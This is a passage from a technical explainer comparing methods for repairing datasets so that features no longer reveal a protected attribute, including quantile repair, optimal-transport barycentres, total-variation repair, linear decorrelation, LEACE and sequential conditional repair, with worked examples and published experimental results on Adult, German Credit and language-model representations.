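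Full repair keeps people in order within their group, so it does not change how their ranks on one feature relate to their ranks on another. Statisticians call this relationship between ranks the copula. For continuous features, separate repair therefore makes the repaired columns jointly independent of S exactly when every group has the same copula. This is the case, for example, when the features are independent of one another within each group.

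Three of Feldman's co-authors soon acknowledged, in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016), that repairing one feature at a time cannot guarantee removing all of an attribute's influence. That paper uses the same repair to measure how much a trained model relies on a given attribute. Johndrow and Lum's remedy is to repair each feature conditional on those already repaired. Some later researchers know of the problem but still repair features separately. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) describes this chained method but adjusts each feature by itself in its application, accepting the loss of joint independence.

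Full repair can leave a large gap between groups on real data, as an example in the documentation of MATLAB's *disparateImpactRemover* function shows. The example repairs five numerical columns of the Adult dataset with respect to race and retrains a classifier on them. The ratios below compare each group's rate of positive predictions in the test set with that of white people.

| Group | Ratio before repair | Ratio after full repair |
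|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Eskimo | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.72 | 0.97 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Other | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 79.6%, but the ratio for Black people, by far the largest of the four groups, barely changed. If the repaired columns had been jointly independent of race, every ratio would have been 1 apart from sampling error. One possible reason they were not is that the columns relate to each other differently across racial groups. Tied values may also have contributed, since two of the five columns are capital gains and capital losses, and most people in Adult have neither.

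### Ties and unordered categories

The proof for a single feature fails when people share a value, because they all get the same rank. Repair can then reveal more about group membership than the original column did. Suppose a column records whether someone has capital gains, and it is 0 for 90% of women and 80% of men and 1 for the rest. In the common distribution, the value is 0 up to rank 0.8, then 0.5 up to rank 0.9, then 1. Women with a 0 all have rank 0.9, so repair changes their value to 0.5. Men with a 0 all have rank 0.8, so they keep 0. The lowest possible BER for predicting sex from this column falls from 0.45 to 0.05.

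*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, which adapts Johndrow and Lum's procedure, explains that drawing a random rank for each tied person solves this. Each woman with a 0 gets a random rank between 0 and 0.9, and each man with a 0 gets one between 0 and 0.8. People with a 1 get random ranks from the rest of their group's range. Both groups then have 80% of their values at 0, 10% at 0.5 and 10% at 1. The drawback is that two women with identical records can receive different values by chance.

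Categorical columns such as occupation have no order, so they can't be used to rank people. Feldman and colleagues left these columns out, but Adler and colleagues found a way to repair them. For each category, they set the target share to the median of the groups' shares, then calculate how to reach the targets while changing as few records as possible. Rounding the target counts down leaves a few records over, which they assign at random.

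In the invented bank's original file, 60% of women and 20% of men are clerical workers, so the target for both is 40%. The bank would relabel 20 clerical women as repair workers and 20 male repair workers as clerical. The shares working under 35 hours are also 60% and 20%, so it would change 40 entries in that column too. If it picks the people at random for each column, the expected total variation distance between the sexes falls from 0.5 to about 0.03. Repairing each column separately works well here because short hours and clerical work go together among both women and men. It would do nothing for the earlier file, in which occupation and hours revealed sex only in combination.

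Adler and colleagues tested the effect of repair on models they had already trained. They hid one attribute in the test data by repairing all the other columns, then counted how many predictions changed. On Adult, a decision tree made the same prediction for 87% of people with sex hidden and 92% with race hidden. Its accuracy was 82% and 83% respectively. They suspected that the random assignment of leftover records had added some noise to the German Credit results.

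### Small groups

The method estimates each group's ranks from data, and a small group gives poor estimates. Feldman and colleagues sort every group into as many buckets as the smallest group has members, and represent each bucket by its median. Everyone in a bucket then gets the same fully repaired value. German Credit has 190 younger and 810 older borrowers, so about four older borrowers share each bucket, and full repair erases the differences among them.

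If the smallest group had only 10 members, there would be 10 buckets, and everyone in the top tenth of a larger group would get the same value. With two groups, that value would also depend on a single person, the only member of the smaller group's top bucket. Repairing for several protected attributes at once makes this worse, since every combination of race, sex and age band is a separate group. Adler and colleagues handle a numerical protected attribute by dividing it into bins and treating each bin as a group, which has the same drawback.

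*Disparate impact remover*, a function in the R package fairmodels, uses at most 101 buckets, and fewer if some group has fewer distinct values. According to its documentation, having few buckets changes the data significantly, and even λ = 0 usually alters values slightly. But if a column contains only 0s and 1s, and more than half of each group has a 0, the code gives everyone a 1 at every repair level. The MATLAB function also limits the number of buckets, to 100 or the size of the smallest group, but it combines the repaired value with the person's original value, so λ = 0 leaves the data unchanged.

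### What the software does

Many researchers use the version in AIF360, an open-source Python toolkit that IBM released. It passes the whole table of features to BlackBoxAuditing, a package that accompanies the two papers by Feldman, Adler and their colleagues. It does not change the labels. It then puts the protected column, S, back into the table, so a model trained on the output receives S itself as an input unless the user deletes that column first.

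AIF360 repairs for one protected attribute at a time. If a dataset lists two, such as race and then sex, and the user repairs for sex, the code writes the race values into the sex column of the repaired table. It also passes race on for repair as an ordinary feature. BlackBoxAuditing itself accepts several protected attributes, according to PyPI's *Sample Implementation of Gradient Feature Auditing (GFA)*. Lale, a Python library with its own interface to AIF360's remover, combines protected attributes differently from Feldman and colleagues. Its reference group contains only people who are in the reference group for every attribute, such as white men. If the repair then compares white men with everyone else, it can leave differences between white women and non-white men, because it pools them in one group.

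The versions also differ in how they handle new data. AIF360 does not store the common distribution, so repairing a test set requires running the whole procedure again, which ranks the people in the test set against one another. According to AIF360's documentation, this matches the treatment of the training data only if each group's features have the same distribution in both sets. The same condition applies to the version from Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, because its separate "fit" step learns nothing from the data. With either version, an applicant's repaired score depends on who else is in the batch, and a lone applicant has nobody to be ranked against. MathWorks' function stores the transformation and can apply it to one person at a time, if the user supplies that person's group.

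## Joint repair of several features by optimal transport

Repairing one column at a time leaves information about S in the data whenever the features relate to each other differently in the two groups. Del Barrio and colleagues instead treat each record as a single point, with one coordinate per feature, and move both groups' points to a common distribution. They choose where each point goes using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible.

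In the earlier example, two test scores had a correlation of 0.5 among women and −0.5 among men. Repairing each score separately changed nothing, and the best auditor was still right two-thirds of the time. The sum of the two scores varies more than their difference among women, and less among men. If the groups are the same size, joint repair shrinks the women's sums by 21% and stretches their differences by 37%, and it does the reverse to the men's. The repaired scores are then uncorrelated and equally spread in both groups, so no auditor can identify a person's group from them better than chance.

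Joint repair no longer keeps people in order on each feature. A woman who scored 1 on both tests gets 0.79 on both, while a woman who scored 0.9 and −0.9 gets 1.23 and −1.23, so they swap places on the first test. Joint repair does keep a weaker property, cyclical monotonicity, which means that exchanging repaired values among people in the same group could never reduce the total squared movement. With a single feature, this is the same as keeping everyone in order.

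### Cost matrix, transport plan and barycentre

The common distribution is the Wasserstein barycentre Q of the two groups' distributions, P₀ and P₁. It minimises

π₀W₂²(P₀, Q) + π₁W₂²(P₁, Q),

where π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population. Feldman and colleagues' quantile method moves both groups equally far, but with these weights the larger group moves less. On Adult, where two-thirds of the people are men, a woman's record would move two-thirds of the way towards the men's values and a man's only one-third of the way towards the women's.

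With two groups, finding the barycentre takes no more work than finding the minimum-cost matching between them. Suppose a dataset records two women, who work 20 and 30 hours a week, and three men, who work 35, 40 and 50. The cost matrix lists the squared distance between each woman's hours and each man's.

| | Man, 35 hours | Man, 40 hours | Man, 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 20 hours | 225 | 400 | 900 |
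| Woman, 30 hours | 25 | 100 | 400 |

With several features, each entry would add up the squared differences in all of them. The rest of the calculation would be the same.

A transport plan specifies how much of each woman's weight to match with each man. Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of matching woman i with man j, and γᵢⱼ the amount matched. The best plan minimises Σ cᵢⱼγᵢⱼ, subject to every γᵢⱼ being non-negative, each woman's amounts adding up to 1/n₀ and each man's to 1/n₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of women and men. Here each woman has half the women's weight to distribute, and each man can take a third of the men's. Each match produces one point of the barycentre, at π₀ times the woman's value plus π₁ times the man's. Women make up 40% of this file, so π₀ = 0.4 and π₁ = 0.6, and matching 20 hours with 35 gives 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 35 = 29.

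| Woman's hours | Man's hours | Amount matched | Repaired hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 1/3 | 29 |
| 20 | 40 | 1/6 | 32 |
| 30 | 40 | 1/6 | 36 |
| 30 | 50 | 1/3 | 42 |

The plan does not use the match with the lowest entry in the cost matrix, which pairs the woman who works 30 hours with the man who works 35. If all of his weight were matched with hers, part of the weight of the woman who works 20 hours would have to be matched with the man who works 50, and the total cost would rise from 292 to at least 358.

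The method has two practical limits. It needs a distance between records, and del Barrio and colleagues leave out categorical columns altogether. The cost matrix also grows quickly with the number of records, and would have more than 500 million entries for the full Adult dataset.

### Why some records must be split

Both women in the example have two matches, and so does the man who works 40 hours. Some people must have more than one match, because two women cannot pair off with three men. Giving each person the average of their repaired values, weighted by the amounts matched, would still let an auditor who knew the five values identify everyone's sex. The women would have 30 and 40 hours and the men 29, 34 and 42, so no woman would share a value with any man.

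Del Barrio and colleagues split the record instead. The woman who worked 20 hours becomes two records, one with 29 hours and a weight of 2/3, and one with 32 hours and a weight of 1/3. The man who worked 40 hours becomes two records with 32 and 36 hours, each with a weight of 1/2. Each sex then has a third of its weight at 29 hours, a sixth at 32, a sixth at 36 and a third at 42, so the repaired hours contain no information about sex.

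The five people have become eight weighted records. In del Barrio and colleagues' example, four people in one group and seven in the other have ten matches between them, so they become 20 weighted records. If the groups are the same size, the best plan can pair people one to one, so no record needs splitting.

Splitting complicates decisions about individuals. The woman who worked 20 hours now has two records, one with two-thirds of her weight and one with a third. If a lender accepts everyone whose repaired hours exceed 30, it rejects the first record and accepts the second. To reach a single decision, it would have to choose one of them at random.

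### The bound on extra error

Del Barrio and colleagues justify the barycentre with a limit on how much accuracy full repair can cost. Let

ηₛ(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, S = s)

be the probability of a favourable label for someone in group s with features x. Assume that moving a record by a distance d changes this probability by at most Kd in either group. Let R(X, S) be the lowest error rate of any classifier that reads the original features and S, and R(X̃) the lowest for any classifier that reads only the repaired features. Their theorem is

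R(X̃) − R(X, S) ≤ 2√2 K [π₀W₂²(P₀, Q) + π₁W₂²(P₁, Q)]^½.

The barycentre makes the expression in brackets as small as possible, which turns the right-hand side into 2√2 K √(π₀π₁) W₂(P₀, P₁). (The preprint's last line has the squared distance here, because it drops a square root.)

The best classifier for the original data predicts 1 whenever ηₛ(x) is above ½. The proof applies this classifier to the repaired record x̃. The prediction changes only if ηₛ(x) and ηₛ(x̃) lie on opposite sides of ½. The extra error is then |2ηₛ(x) − 1|, which is at most 2|ηₛ(x) − ηₛ(x̃)| and therefore at most 2K times the distance the record moved. Averaging over all records gives the bound.

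This argument has a gap because the classifier in the proof compares ηₛ(x̃) with ½ and so requires S as an input, whereas R(X̃) covers only classifiers that do not use S. Suppose that X is independent of S, that Y = S, and that the groups are equally large. Both groups already have the same distribution of X, so no record has to move and W₂(P₀, P₁) is zero. The assumption about K also holds, since η₀ is 0 everywhere and η₁ is 1 everywhere. The theorem then implies that repair does not reduce accuracy. But the best classifier that uses X and S is always right, while any classifier that uses only X̃ is wrong half the time.

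The bound holds under either of two extra conditions. The first is that the classifier may use S when it makes predictions, but this would defeat the purpose of the repair, because such a classifier could accept everyone in one group and no one in the other. The second, more useful condition is that the same features predict the same label in both groups, so that η₀ = η₁. The invented bank's file meets this second condition, since women and men in the same row repaid at the same rate.

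The published version does not seem to have closed the gap. A chapter of Gordaliza Pastor's doctoral thesis, *Fair Learning*, presents the content of the paper that del Barrio and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. The chapter states the theorem without either condition, and its proof contains the same step.

Even where the bound holds, it can be loose. For the two test scores above, W₂ is 0.73. If one unit of movement changes the chance of a favourable label by at most 0.1, the bound allows 10 percentage points of extra error. A slightly sharper last step in the proof removes the factor √2 and lowers this to 7. The bound also increases with movement in features that have nothing to do with Y. If the label jumps at a threshold, as in the firefighters' data, where the pass mark was 70%, no finite K exists and the bound gives no limit. Del Barrio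 and colleagues treat the result only as guidance for choosing the common distribution.

### Partial repair by distance or by chance

Geometric repair moves every record a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired position. Del Barrio and colleagues object that this reduces the Wasserstein distance between the groups, but an auditor's success depends on the total variation distance.

Their example has one feature, spread evenly between 4 and 5 in one group and between −5 and −4 in the other. The barycentre is spread evenly between −½ and ½, so full repair moves everybody by 4.5. At repair level λ, the groups occupy

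[4 − 4.5λ, 5 − 4.5λ] and [−5 + 4.5λ, −4 + 4.5λ].

The gap between these intervals is 8 − 9λ, which reaches zero at λ = 8/9. By then the Wasserstein distance has fallen from 9 to 1, but an auditor can still tell the groups apart without error. Beyond that point total variation is 9(1 − λ), so it is still 0.45 at λ = 0.95. The further apart the groups start, the larger λ must be before they overlap. Gordaliza Pastor simulated groups that began between 10 and 11 and between −11 and −10, and the disparate impact ratio of a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) did not start to rise until λ was about 0.95.

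Del Barrio and colleagues propose random repair as an alternative. It fully repairs each record with probability λ and otherwise leaves it alone. Group s then has the distribution λQ + (1 − λ)Pₛ. Both groups share the part λQ, so it cancels when we compare them, and the total variation distance after repair is

(1 − λ) TV(P₀, P₁) ≤ 1 − λ.

In the example above, random repair at λ = 8/9 leaves a total variation of 0.11, while geometric repair leaves 1. Random repair has a smaller advantage when the groups already overlap. For the invented SAT scores, random half repair raises the lowest possible BER from 0.15 to 0.32, and geometric half repair raises it to 0.30.

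A data producer can also use the formula to choose λ in advance. A rule that accepts 30% of the disadvantaged group is sure to have a disparate impact ratio of at least 0.8 if total variation is no more than 0.075. Random repair meets this limit at λ = 0.925 for any two groups, and at λ = 0.85 if total variation starts at 0.5, as in the invented bank's file.

However, total variation is an average over the whole group, and random repair protects people unevenly. At λ = 0.5 in the example with intervals, half the people have values between −½ and ½ that reveal nothing about their group, while the other half keep their original values, which identify it with certainty. Two people with identical records can also end up with very different records by chance.

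### The experiment on Adult

Del Barrio and colleagues tested their methods on 29,825 records from Adult, with sex as the protected attribute. They used only five numerical columns: age, education level, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest on 27,325 unaltered records, then repaired the other 2,500 and ran the trained models on them.

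| Repair of the test data | Logistic regression: error | Ratio | Random forest: error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.64% | 0.496 | 16.80% | 0.484 |
| Joint, with split records | 20.77% | 1 | 20.45% | 1 |
| Joint, with averaged records | 21.80% | 0.937 | 22.72% | 1.100 |
| Feature by feature | 21.32% | 0.940 | 21.52% | 1.091 |

The ratios are exactly 1 because splitting gives the women and men in the test set identical distributions, so any classifier must accept the same share of each. The ratio could differ from 1 in a new sample, and the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.9 to 1.1.

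Logistic regression had little accuracy to lose, because even before repair it was only three percentage points better than predicting a low income for everyone in Adult, which is wrong about 24% of the time. The random forest better shows how much repair reduces accuracy, because it started about seven points above this baseline and lost half of that advantage.

Neither model was trained on repaired records, so the errors might be lower if users trained on repaired data, as they would if a data producer released it to them.

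In this experiment, joint repair had lower errors than feature-by-feature repair only when records were split. With averaged records, joint repair had higher errors and came no closer to a ratio of 1. Some of these differences could be due to chance in a test set of this size. Both confidence intervals for the feature-by-feature ratios include 1, so the experiment does not show that repairing these columns separately leaves a gap between women and men. The argument for joint repair therefore depends on examples like the two test scores, where separate repair changes nothing.

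Splitting does not always reduce errors either. Gordaliza Pastor simulated 600 people in one group and 400 in the other, with five features each. Full repair raised the error of a logistic regression from 9.4% to 16.3% with averaged records and to 18.7% with split ones. Labels in the two groups followed different formulas, a case the excess-risk bound does not cover.

The results for partial repair are mixed too. On Adult, logistic regression reached the 0.8 threshold at λ = 0.3 with random repair (20.68% error) and at λ = 0.55 with geometric repair (21.36% error). The random forest needed λ = 0.5 with both, and its error was 19.27% with random repair and 20.76% with geometric. In the simulation, random repair again reached a ratio of 0.8 at a lower λ (0.475 versus 0.7), but with a higher error (15.4% versus 13.7%). Because the random version splits records and the geometric version averages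 them, these experiments do not isolate the effect of repairing by chance rather than by distance.

### New records

A transport plan covers only the people in the sample. If a new applicant works 33 hours, the plan for the two women and three men does not determine her repaired value. The producer could add her to the file and compute a new plan, but that is slow and would change the repaired values of people already in the file.

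De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, extend the existing plan to new records instead. For each group, they start from the original records xᵢ and their repaired versions x̃ᵢ, and find a number ψᵢ for each person such that xᵢ · x̃ⱼ − ψⱼ is largest when j = i. The dot means multiplying the two records feature by feature and summing the results. Cyclical monotonicity guarantees that such numbers exist. They then replace a new record x with the x̃ⱼ that makes x · x̃ⱼ − ψⱼ largest.

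This rule gives every new person the repaired record of someone already in the sample, so a tiny change in x can cause a jump in the repaired record. De-Diego and colleagues therefore add a smoothing step, which gives similar people similar repaired values while leaving the original sample's repaired values unchanged. With one feature, the whole procedure fills in the gaps between known points with a curve that never decreases.

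For samples of 200 people per group and one feature, recomputing the plan to include one new person from each group took 4.6 seconds, while interpolation took 0.02 seconds.

The method still requires each new person's group label, and it assumes new people come from the same distributions as the old ones. It also gives every record a single repaired value, so it cannot reproduce split records.

De-Diego and colleagues tested it by training models on repaired records and running them on new records repaired by interpolation. In simulated data with five features, they repaired only the first. With 200 people in each group, the ratio for logistic regression rose from 0.45 to 0.76, and accuracy fell from 82% to 75%. For gradient boosting, the ratio rose from 0.56 to 0.69, and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 87.8%. It is unsurprising that the ratios stayed well below 1, since the other four features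 still differed between the groups.

On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, they repaired only the amount borrowed.

| Model | Ratio without repair | Ratio, interpolation without smoothing | Ratio, interpolation with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Decision tree | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Accuracy changed by two percentage points at most. Smoothing brought gradient boosting much closer to parity but moved the decision tree further from it. These results are averages over ten test sets, each with only about 19 younger borrowers, and the ratio typically varied by about 0.1 from one test set to the next. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the repair itself helped.

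### Archives without group labels

Many organisations hold large archives that do not record S. In *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) give the example of an employer whose applicants all report their education and career history, while only a few volunteer their gender and religion in a survey. The researchers design the repair on this small labelled sample and then apply it to the archive.

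To cover archive records that match nobody in the sample, the method computes the transport plan between interpolated values of each feature instead of between people. Using a limited set of values also makes the plan much smaller, so applying it takes less computation. The method moves both groups to the midpoint between their distributions, whatever the groups' sizes, so that the expected change is the same for each.

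Langbridge and colleagues repair the data separately at each level of an unprotected attribute, such as whether a person went to college. If white people are more likely than non-white people to have gone to college, they regard that as a difference in society that data repair should leave alone. They want to remove only the racial differences among people with the same education. This guarantees equal acceptance rates only within each education level, although they describe it as sufficient for demographic parity. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other went to college, a model that accepts exactly the people who went to college has a disparate impact ratio of 0.5, even after a perfect repair of this kind.

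The larger difficulty is that applying the repair to the archive also requires S, the group label, for each record. Langbridge and colleagues assume these labels exist or can be estimated from the other columns, and they report effective repair of labelled archive records from simulated data and Adult. Estimated labels would work less well. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and averages of ½ and −½. Correct repair moves every record by ½ towards the other group's average, which closes the gap. If the producer has to guess each person's group from the feature itself, 31% of the guesses are wrong, so those records move the wrong way and the gap shrinks only from 1 to 0.62.

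The archive must also come from the same population as the labelled sample. Volunteers who answer a survey about their religion may not be typical applicants, and an archive that goes back decades may describe a different labour market.

### A barycentre based on total variation

Farokhi (2021), in *Optimal Pre-Processing to Achieve Fairness and Its Relationship with Total Variation Barycenter*, measures both fairness and lost utility by total variation distance instead of Wasserstein distance. For each group and each possible record, the method chooses the probabilities of changing that record into every other possible record. It minimises the average total variation distance between the original and altered distributions of features and label within each group. The distance between the two groups' altered features must stay within a chosen limit ρ, and setting ρ = 0 gives full repair.

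This measure is directly linked to accuracy, because the accuracy of an unchanged model cannot change by more than the average distance between the original and altered data. (Farokhi's stated bound is twice as large as necessary.) The link does not depend on a smoothness constant such as K. The method also needs no distance between records, so it can handle unordered categories such as occupation.

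In the invented bank's file, total variation between the sexes is 0.5 and the groups are equally large, so full repair must alter at least a quarter of the records. The repair described at the start changed 50 of the 200, so it is optimal by this measure. Changing 50 women's records and no men's would also be optimal.

If the groups differ in size, the full repair with the least total movement changes only the smaller group. The distances from the two original distributions to a common one must add up to at least the distance between the groups, so the total over all people is smallest when only the smaller group moves. On Adult, this would mean changing women's records until they followed the men's distribution. The Wasserstein barycentre moves both groups because it minimises squared distances, which penalise long moves more heavily.

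Total variation also gives all changes equal weight, whatever their size. Changing 60 weekly hours to 59 counts as much as changing them to 10, so a repair that is optimal by this measure can still badly distort individual records.

Farokhi applied the method to weekly hours and years of education in the Adult dataset. With ρ = 0.1, women and men looked very similar at long hours, but women were still more common at short ones. With ρ = 0, the two distributions were identical. Farokhi plotted the upper bound on lost utility against the bound on unfairness, but the plot does not show how much accuracy a trained model would lose.

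The same paper considers adding random noise without using S. Under differential privacy, no output may be more than e^ε times as likely from one original record as from another. Farokhi proves that total variation between the groups is then at most 1 − e^(−ε). To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.075, ε must be about 0.08, so any two people's records would have to produce each output with probabilities within about 8% of each other, which would hide nearly all other information in the records as well as the group.

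Farokhi's version that uses S is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently, and Farokhi presents it as much easier to compute than the Wasserstein barycentre. But it has 2m² unknowns, where m is the number of different records that are possible. A table with 100 possible records gives 20,000 unknowns. Ten columns with ten values each allow 10 billion different records, which gives 2 × 10²⁰ unknowns.

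## Linear decorrelation and sequential repair

Optimal transport alters whole records at once, which becomes computationally demanding as the number of columns grows. Two repair methods based on ordinary regression need less computation. Linear decorrelation gives every group the same average on each feature. Sequential repair, developed by Johndrow and Lum, goes further and can make all the features jointly independent of S if its regression models are correct.

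### Subtracting what S predicts

In linear decorrelation, the data producer regresses each feature on S and subtracts the part that S predicts. For a partial repair, the producer blends the result with the original feature. Let X be the table of features and S the protected column or columns, all with their averages subtracted. Then

X̃ = X − λ S(SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀX.

The term (SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀX contains the regression coefficients, and multiplying it by S gives the predictions. The producer can add the original averages back afterwards.

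With a binary S, the prediction for each person is their group's mean, so full repair shifts each group by a constant. In the invented SAT scores, women average 550 and men 400, so if the groups are the same size, each woman loses 75 points and each man gains 75. Both groups then average 475, but the standard deviation is still 100 for women and 50 for men. An auditor who guesses "woman" for every score more than 68 points from 475 has a BER of 0.34. An auditor could get 0.15 with the original scores and would get 0.5 after full quantile repair.

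Fairlearn, an open-source Python package, offers this method as CorrelationRemover, where alpha is the repair level. Tessl's *Preprocessing*, a guide to the package, describes it as helping to ensure that a model cannot infer the protected attributes from the other features. This overstates the protection against models that can use more than averages.

He, Burghardt and Lerman (2019), in *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization*, derive the same formula from geometry. They treat each column as a vector with one coordinate per person. Two centred columns are uncorrelated when their vectors are at right angles, so the closest uncorrelated version of a feature is its projection onto the space at right angles to S. Their λ is reversed, so 0 means full removal. The calculation took less than 200 milliseconds on the Adult dataset with 103 features. They also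 prove that a linear regression on fully repaired features gives each feature the same weight as a regression on the original features plus S, which makes the repaired model easy to interpret.

### What equal means guarantee

Suppose an auditor gives each record a score b + w·x̃ and chooses b and w to minimise a convex loss, as logistic regression does. A group's average loss is at least as large as the loss at its average score. The two groups have equal feature means, so their average scores are the same. Giving everyone that score would therefore do at least as well, so no linear auditor can improve on a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) also proves the converse, that if no linear auditor can improve on a constant guess under any convex loss, the group means must be equal.

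This guarantee doesn't cover differences in spread. Suppose one group's values follow N(0, 1) and the other's follow N(0, 9), so their standard deviations are 1 and 3. The means are already equal, so linear removal changes nothing. An auditor who guesses the second group whenever |x| exceeds 1.57 misclassifies about 12% of the first group and 40% of the second, a BER of about 0.26.

The guarantee also covers only the loss that a linear auditor minimises in training, not its BER. In the same example, 30% of the second group but 6% of the first have values above 1.57. A lender that uses the linear rule of accepting everyone above that cut-off has a disparate impact ratio of 0.19. The same rule predicts group membership with a BER of 0.38. *LEACE* lists statistical parity among the consequences of equal means, but this can hold only for average scores, not for acceptance rates.

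Columns of 0s and 1s are a worse problem. The earlier capital gains column is 0 for 90% of women and 80% of men. With groups of equal size, full linear repair adds 0.05 to every woman's value and subtracts 0.05 from every man's. Women then have 0.05 or 1.05, and men have −0.05 or 0.95. A decision tree can identify each person's sex from this column alone, so the lowest possible BER falls from 0.45 to 0.

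### Results on the standard datasets

He and colleagues tested the method on German Credit, COMPAS and Adult, using five kinds of classifier. The repaired features had an average correlation of at least 0.993 with the originals. At most levels of fairness, their models were more accurate than those from earlier fairness methods. They attribute this partly to being able to choose whichever classifier works best on the repaired data. Their German Credit results are for gender, which that dataset does not properly record.

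On Adult, with age as the protected attribute, all five classifiers predicted income with 84% or 85% accuracy after full repair, compared with 75% for always guessing the more common label. For each classifier, He and colleagues then trained auditors to predict the protected attribute from its output. Always guessing the larger group was right 67% of the time. The auditors did no better for three classifiers, but reached 72% for the random forest and 73% for a nonlinear support vector machine.

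The 0/1 columns may explain part of this leak. Adult has 14 original features and the version in this experiment has 104, so most of the 104 must be 0/1 codes for categories. The auditors had only one predicted probability per person, and an auditor with all the repaired columns could have found more group information.

### Removal without knowing S

Subtracting group means requires S for every record, including those of new applicants. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) needs S only to fit the transformation. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) explains that the fitted transformation can then be applied to a record without S.

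For a binary S, LEACE amounts to replacing S with a prediction of it. The producer first predicts S from all the features by linear regression. Let Ŝ be this prediction with its average subtracted. The producer then regresses each feature on Ŝ and subtracts the result:

X̃ = X − Ŝ Cov(X, S) / Var(Ŝ).

The covariance between X̃ and S is then zero. *LEACE* proves that no other linear transformation of the features, even with an added constant, achieves this with a smaller average squared change. Because the transformation uses only X, it also cannot make the groups easier to tell apart, which subtracting group means did with the 0/1 column.

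The data loses one dimension. This matters little for a language model's representation of a text, which may contain hundreds of numbers, but it can ruin a small table. If the SAT score is the only column, Ŝ is a rescaled copy of it, so LEACE would give everyone the same score. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* gives an example with as many quantities to hide as features. Although the correlations are weak, LEACE has to make every feature constant.

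*LEACE* tested the method on biographies represented by the language model BERT, with gender as the protected attribute. Logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance. Accuracy in predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier on the altered representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158. The refitted results are more relevant to a data producer, because users who receive altered data will usually train their own models.

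A nonlinear auditor can still recover an attribute after linear removal, a limitation that *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) also points out.

### Protecting information about the task

LEACE keeps the changes small without regard to Y. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds the condition that the features' covariance with Y must not change. Its method, SPLICE, still removes all covariance between the features and S. The producer must know Y in advance, and the method fails if the features vary with S and Y in the same direction.

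SPLICE has less of an advantage over LEACE when users retrain their models. Holstege and colleagues prove that the two methods give identical predictions if the user fits a linear or logistic regression without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The two altered datasets contain the same information, since an invertible linear map turns one into the other. The methods' results differ in practice when the user adds regularisation or feeds the altered data to an existing model. With regularised logistic regression on the biographies, SPLICE was more accurate than LEACE when profession and gender were strongly correlated.

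Holstege and colleagues also altered the last layer of the language model Llama 2 7B without retraining it. They measured how words for professions affected the odds that the model would continue with "he" instead of "she". They wanted to remove the effect of stereotypes (as with "plumber") and keep the effect of factual gender (as with "waitress"). Each number below is the factor by which the odds changed when a word's stereotype or factual-gender score rose by one point, so 1 means no effect.

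| Version | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| After LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| After SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |

In Llama 3 8B, the factual effect fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLICE and to 7.68 with LEACE. Preserving covariance with Y, as SPLICE does, therefore retained more of the effect, but it did not preserve the model's behaviour.

### Repairing features in sequence

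Linear removal leaves differences in spread, and it also leaves differences in how features relate to each other. Johndrow and Lum's method addresses both. It repairs the first feature by quantiles within each group, as Feldman and colleagues do. For every later feature, it ranks each person among people with the same S and the same values on the features already repaired:

Uⱼ = F(Xⱼ | S, X̃₁, …, X̃ⱼ₋₁), X̃ⱼ = Gⱼ⁻¹(Uⱼ).

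Here F is the conditional distribution of the feature, and Gⱼ is a shared target distribution. Johndrow and Lum recommend setting Gⱼ to the feature's original distribution in the whole dataset, so that users still see a familiar range of values. For features with ties, such as counts, they draw a random rank within the tied range.

The rank Uⱼ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the values of S and the earlier repaired features. X̃ⱼ is therefore independent of all of them together. Multiplying the distributions for each step gives

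p(x̃₁, …, x̃ₚ | s) = p(x̃₁) p(x̃₂) … p(x̃ₚ).

The right-hand side does not contain s, so the repaired features are jointly independent of S. They are also independent of one another, which is more than hiding the group requires. Even if age and prior arrests were correlated within every racial group, they are uncorrelated in the repaired file.

Take the two test scores with a correlation of 0.5 among women and −0.5 among men. The first score already has the same distribution in both groups, so it stays as it is. The second becomes

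(X₂ − 0.5X₁)/0.87 for women and (X₂ + 0.5X₁)/0.87 for men.

A woman who scored 1 on both tests now has 1 and 0.58, while a man with the same scores has 1 and 1.73. An auditor can no longer guess a person's sex from the scores better than chance. The average squared change is 0.27, twice that of joint repair by optimal transport. Johndrow and Lum acknowledge that their method makes the smallest possible change only when there is one feature.

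### The order of the features

The order of repair, which Johndrow and Lum call arbitrary, doesn't affect independence but can affect utility. Suppose the label depends only on the first test score. Repairing that score first leaves it intact, but if the producer repairs it second, the two repaired columns together can explain at most 75% of its variance. A producer who knows which features matter most for prediction therefore has a reason to repair them early.

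The order of repair also changes what a column means. The first repaired feature measures where someone stands within their own group. Each later feature measures only what S and the earlier repaired features could not predict, which is harder to explain to a judge or a loan applicant.

Johndrow and Lum started with the features whose distributions were hardest to describe, because features early in the order have less to condition on and so need simpler models.

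### The recidivism application

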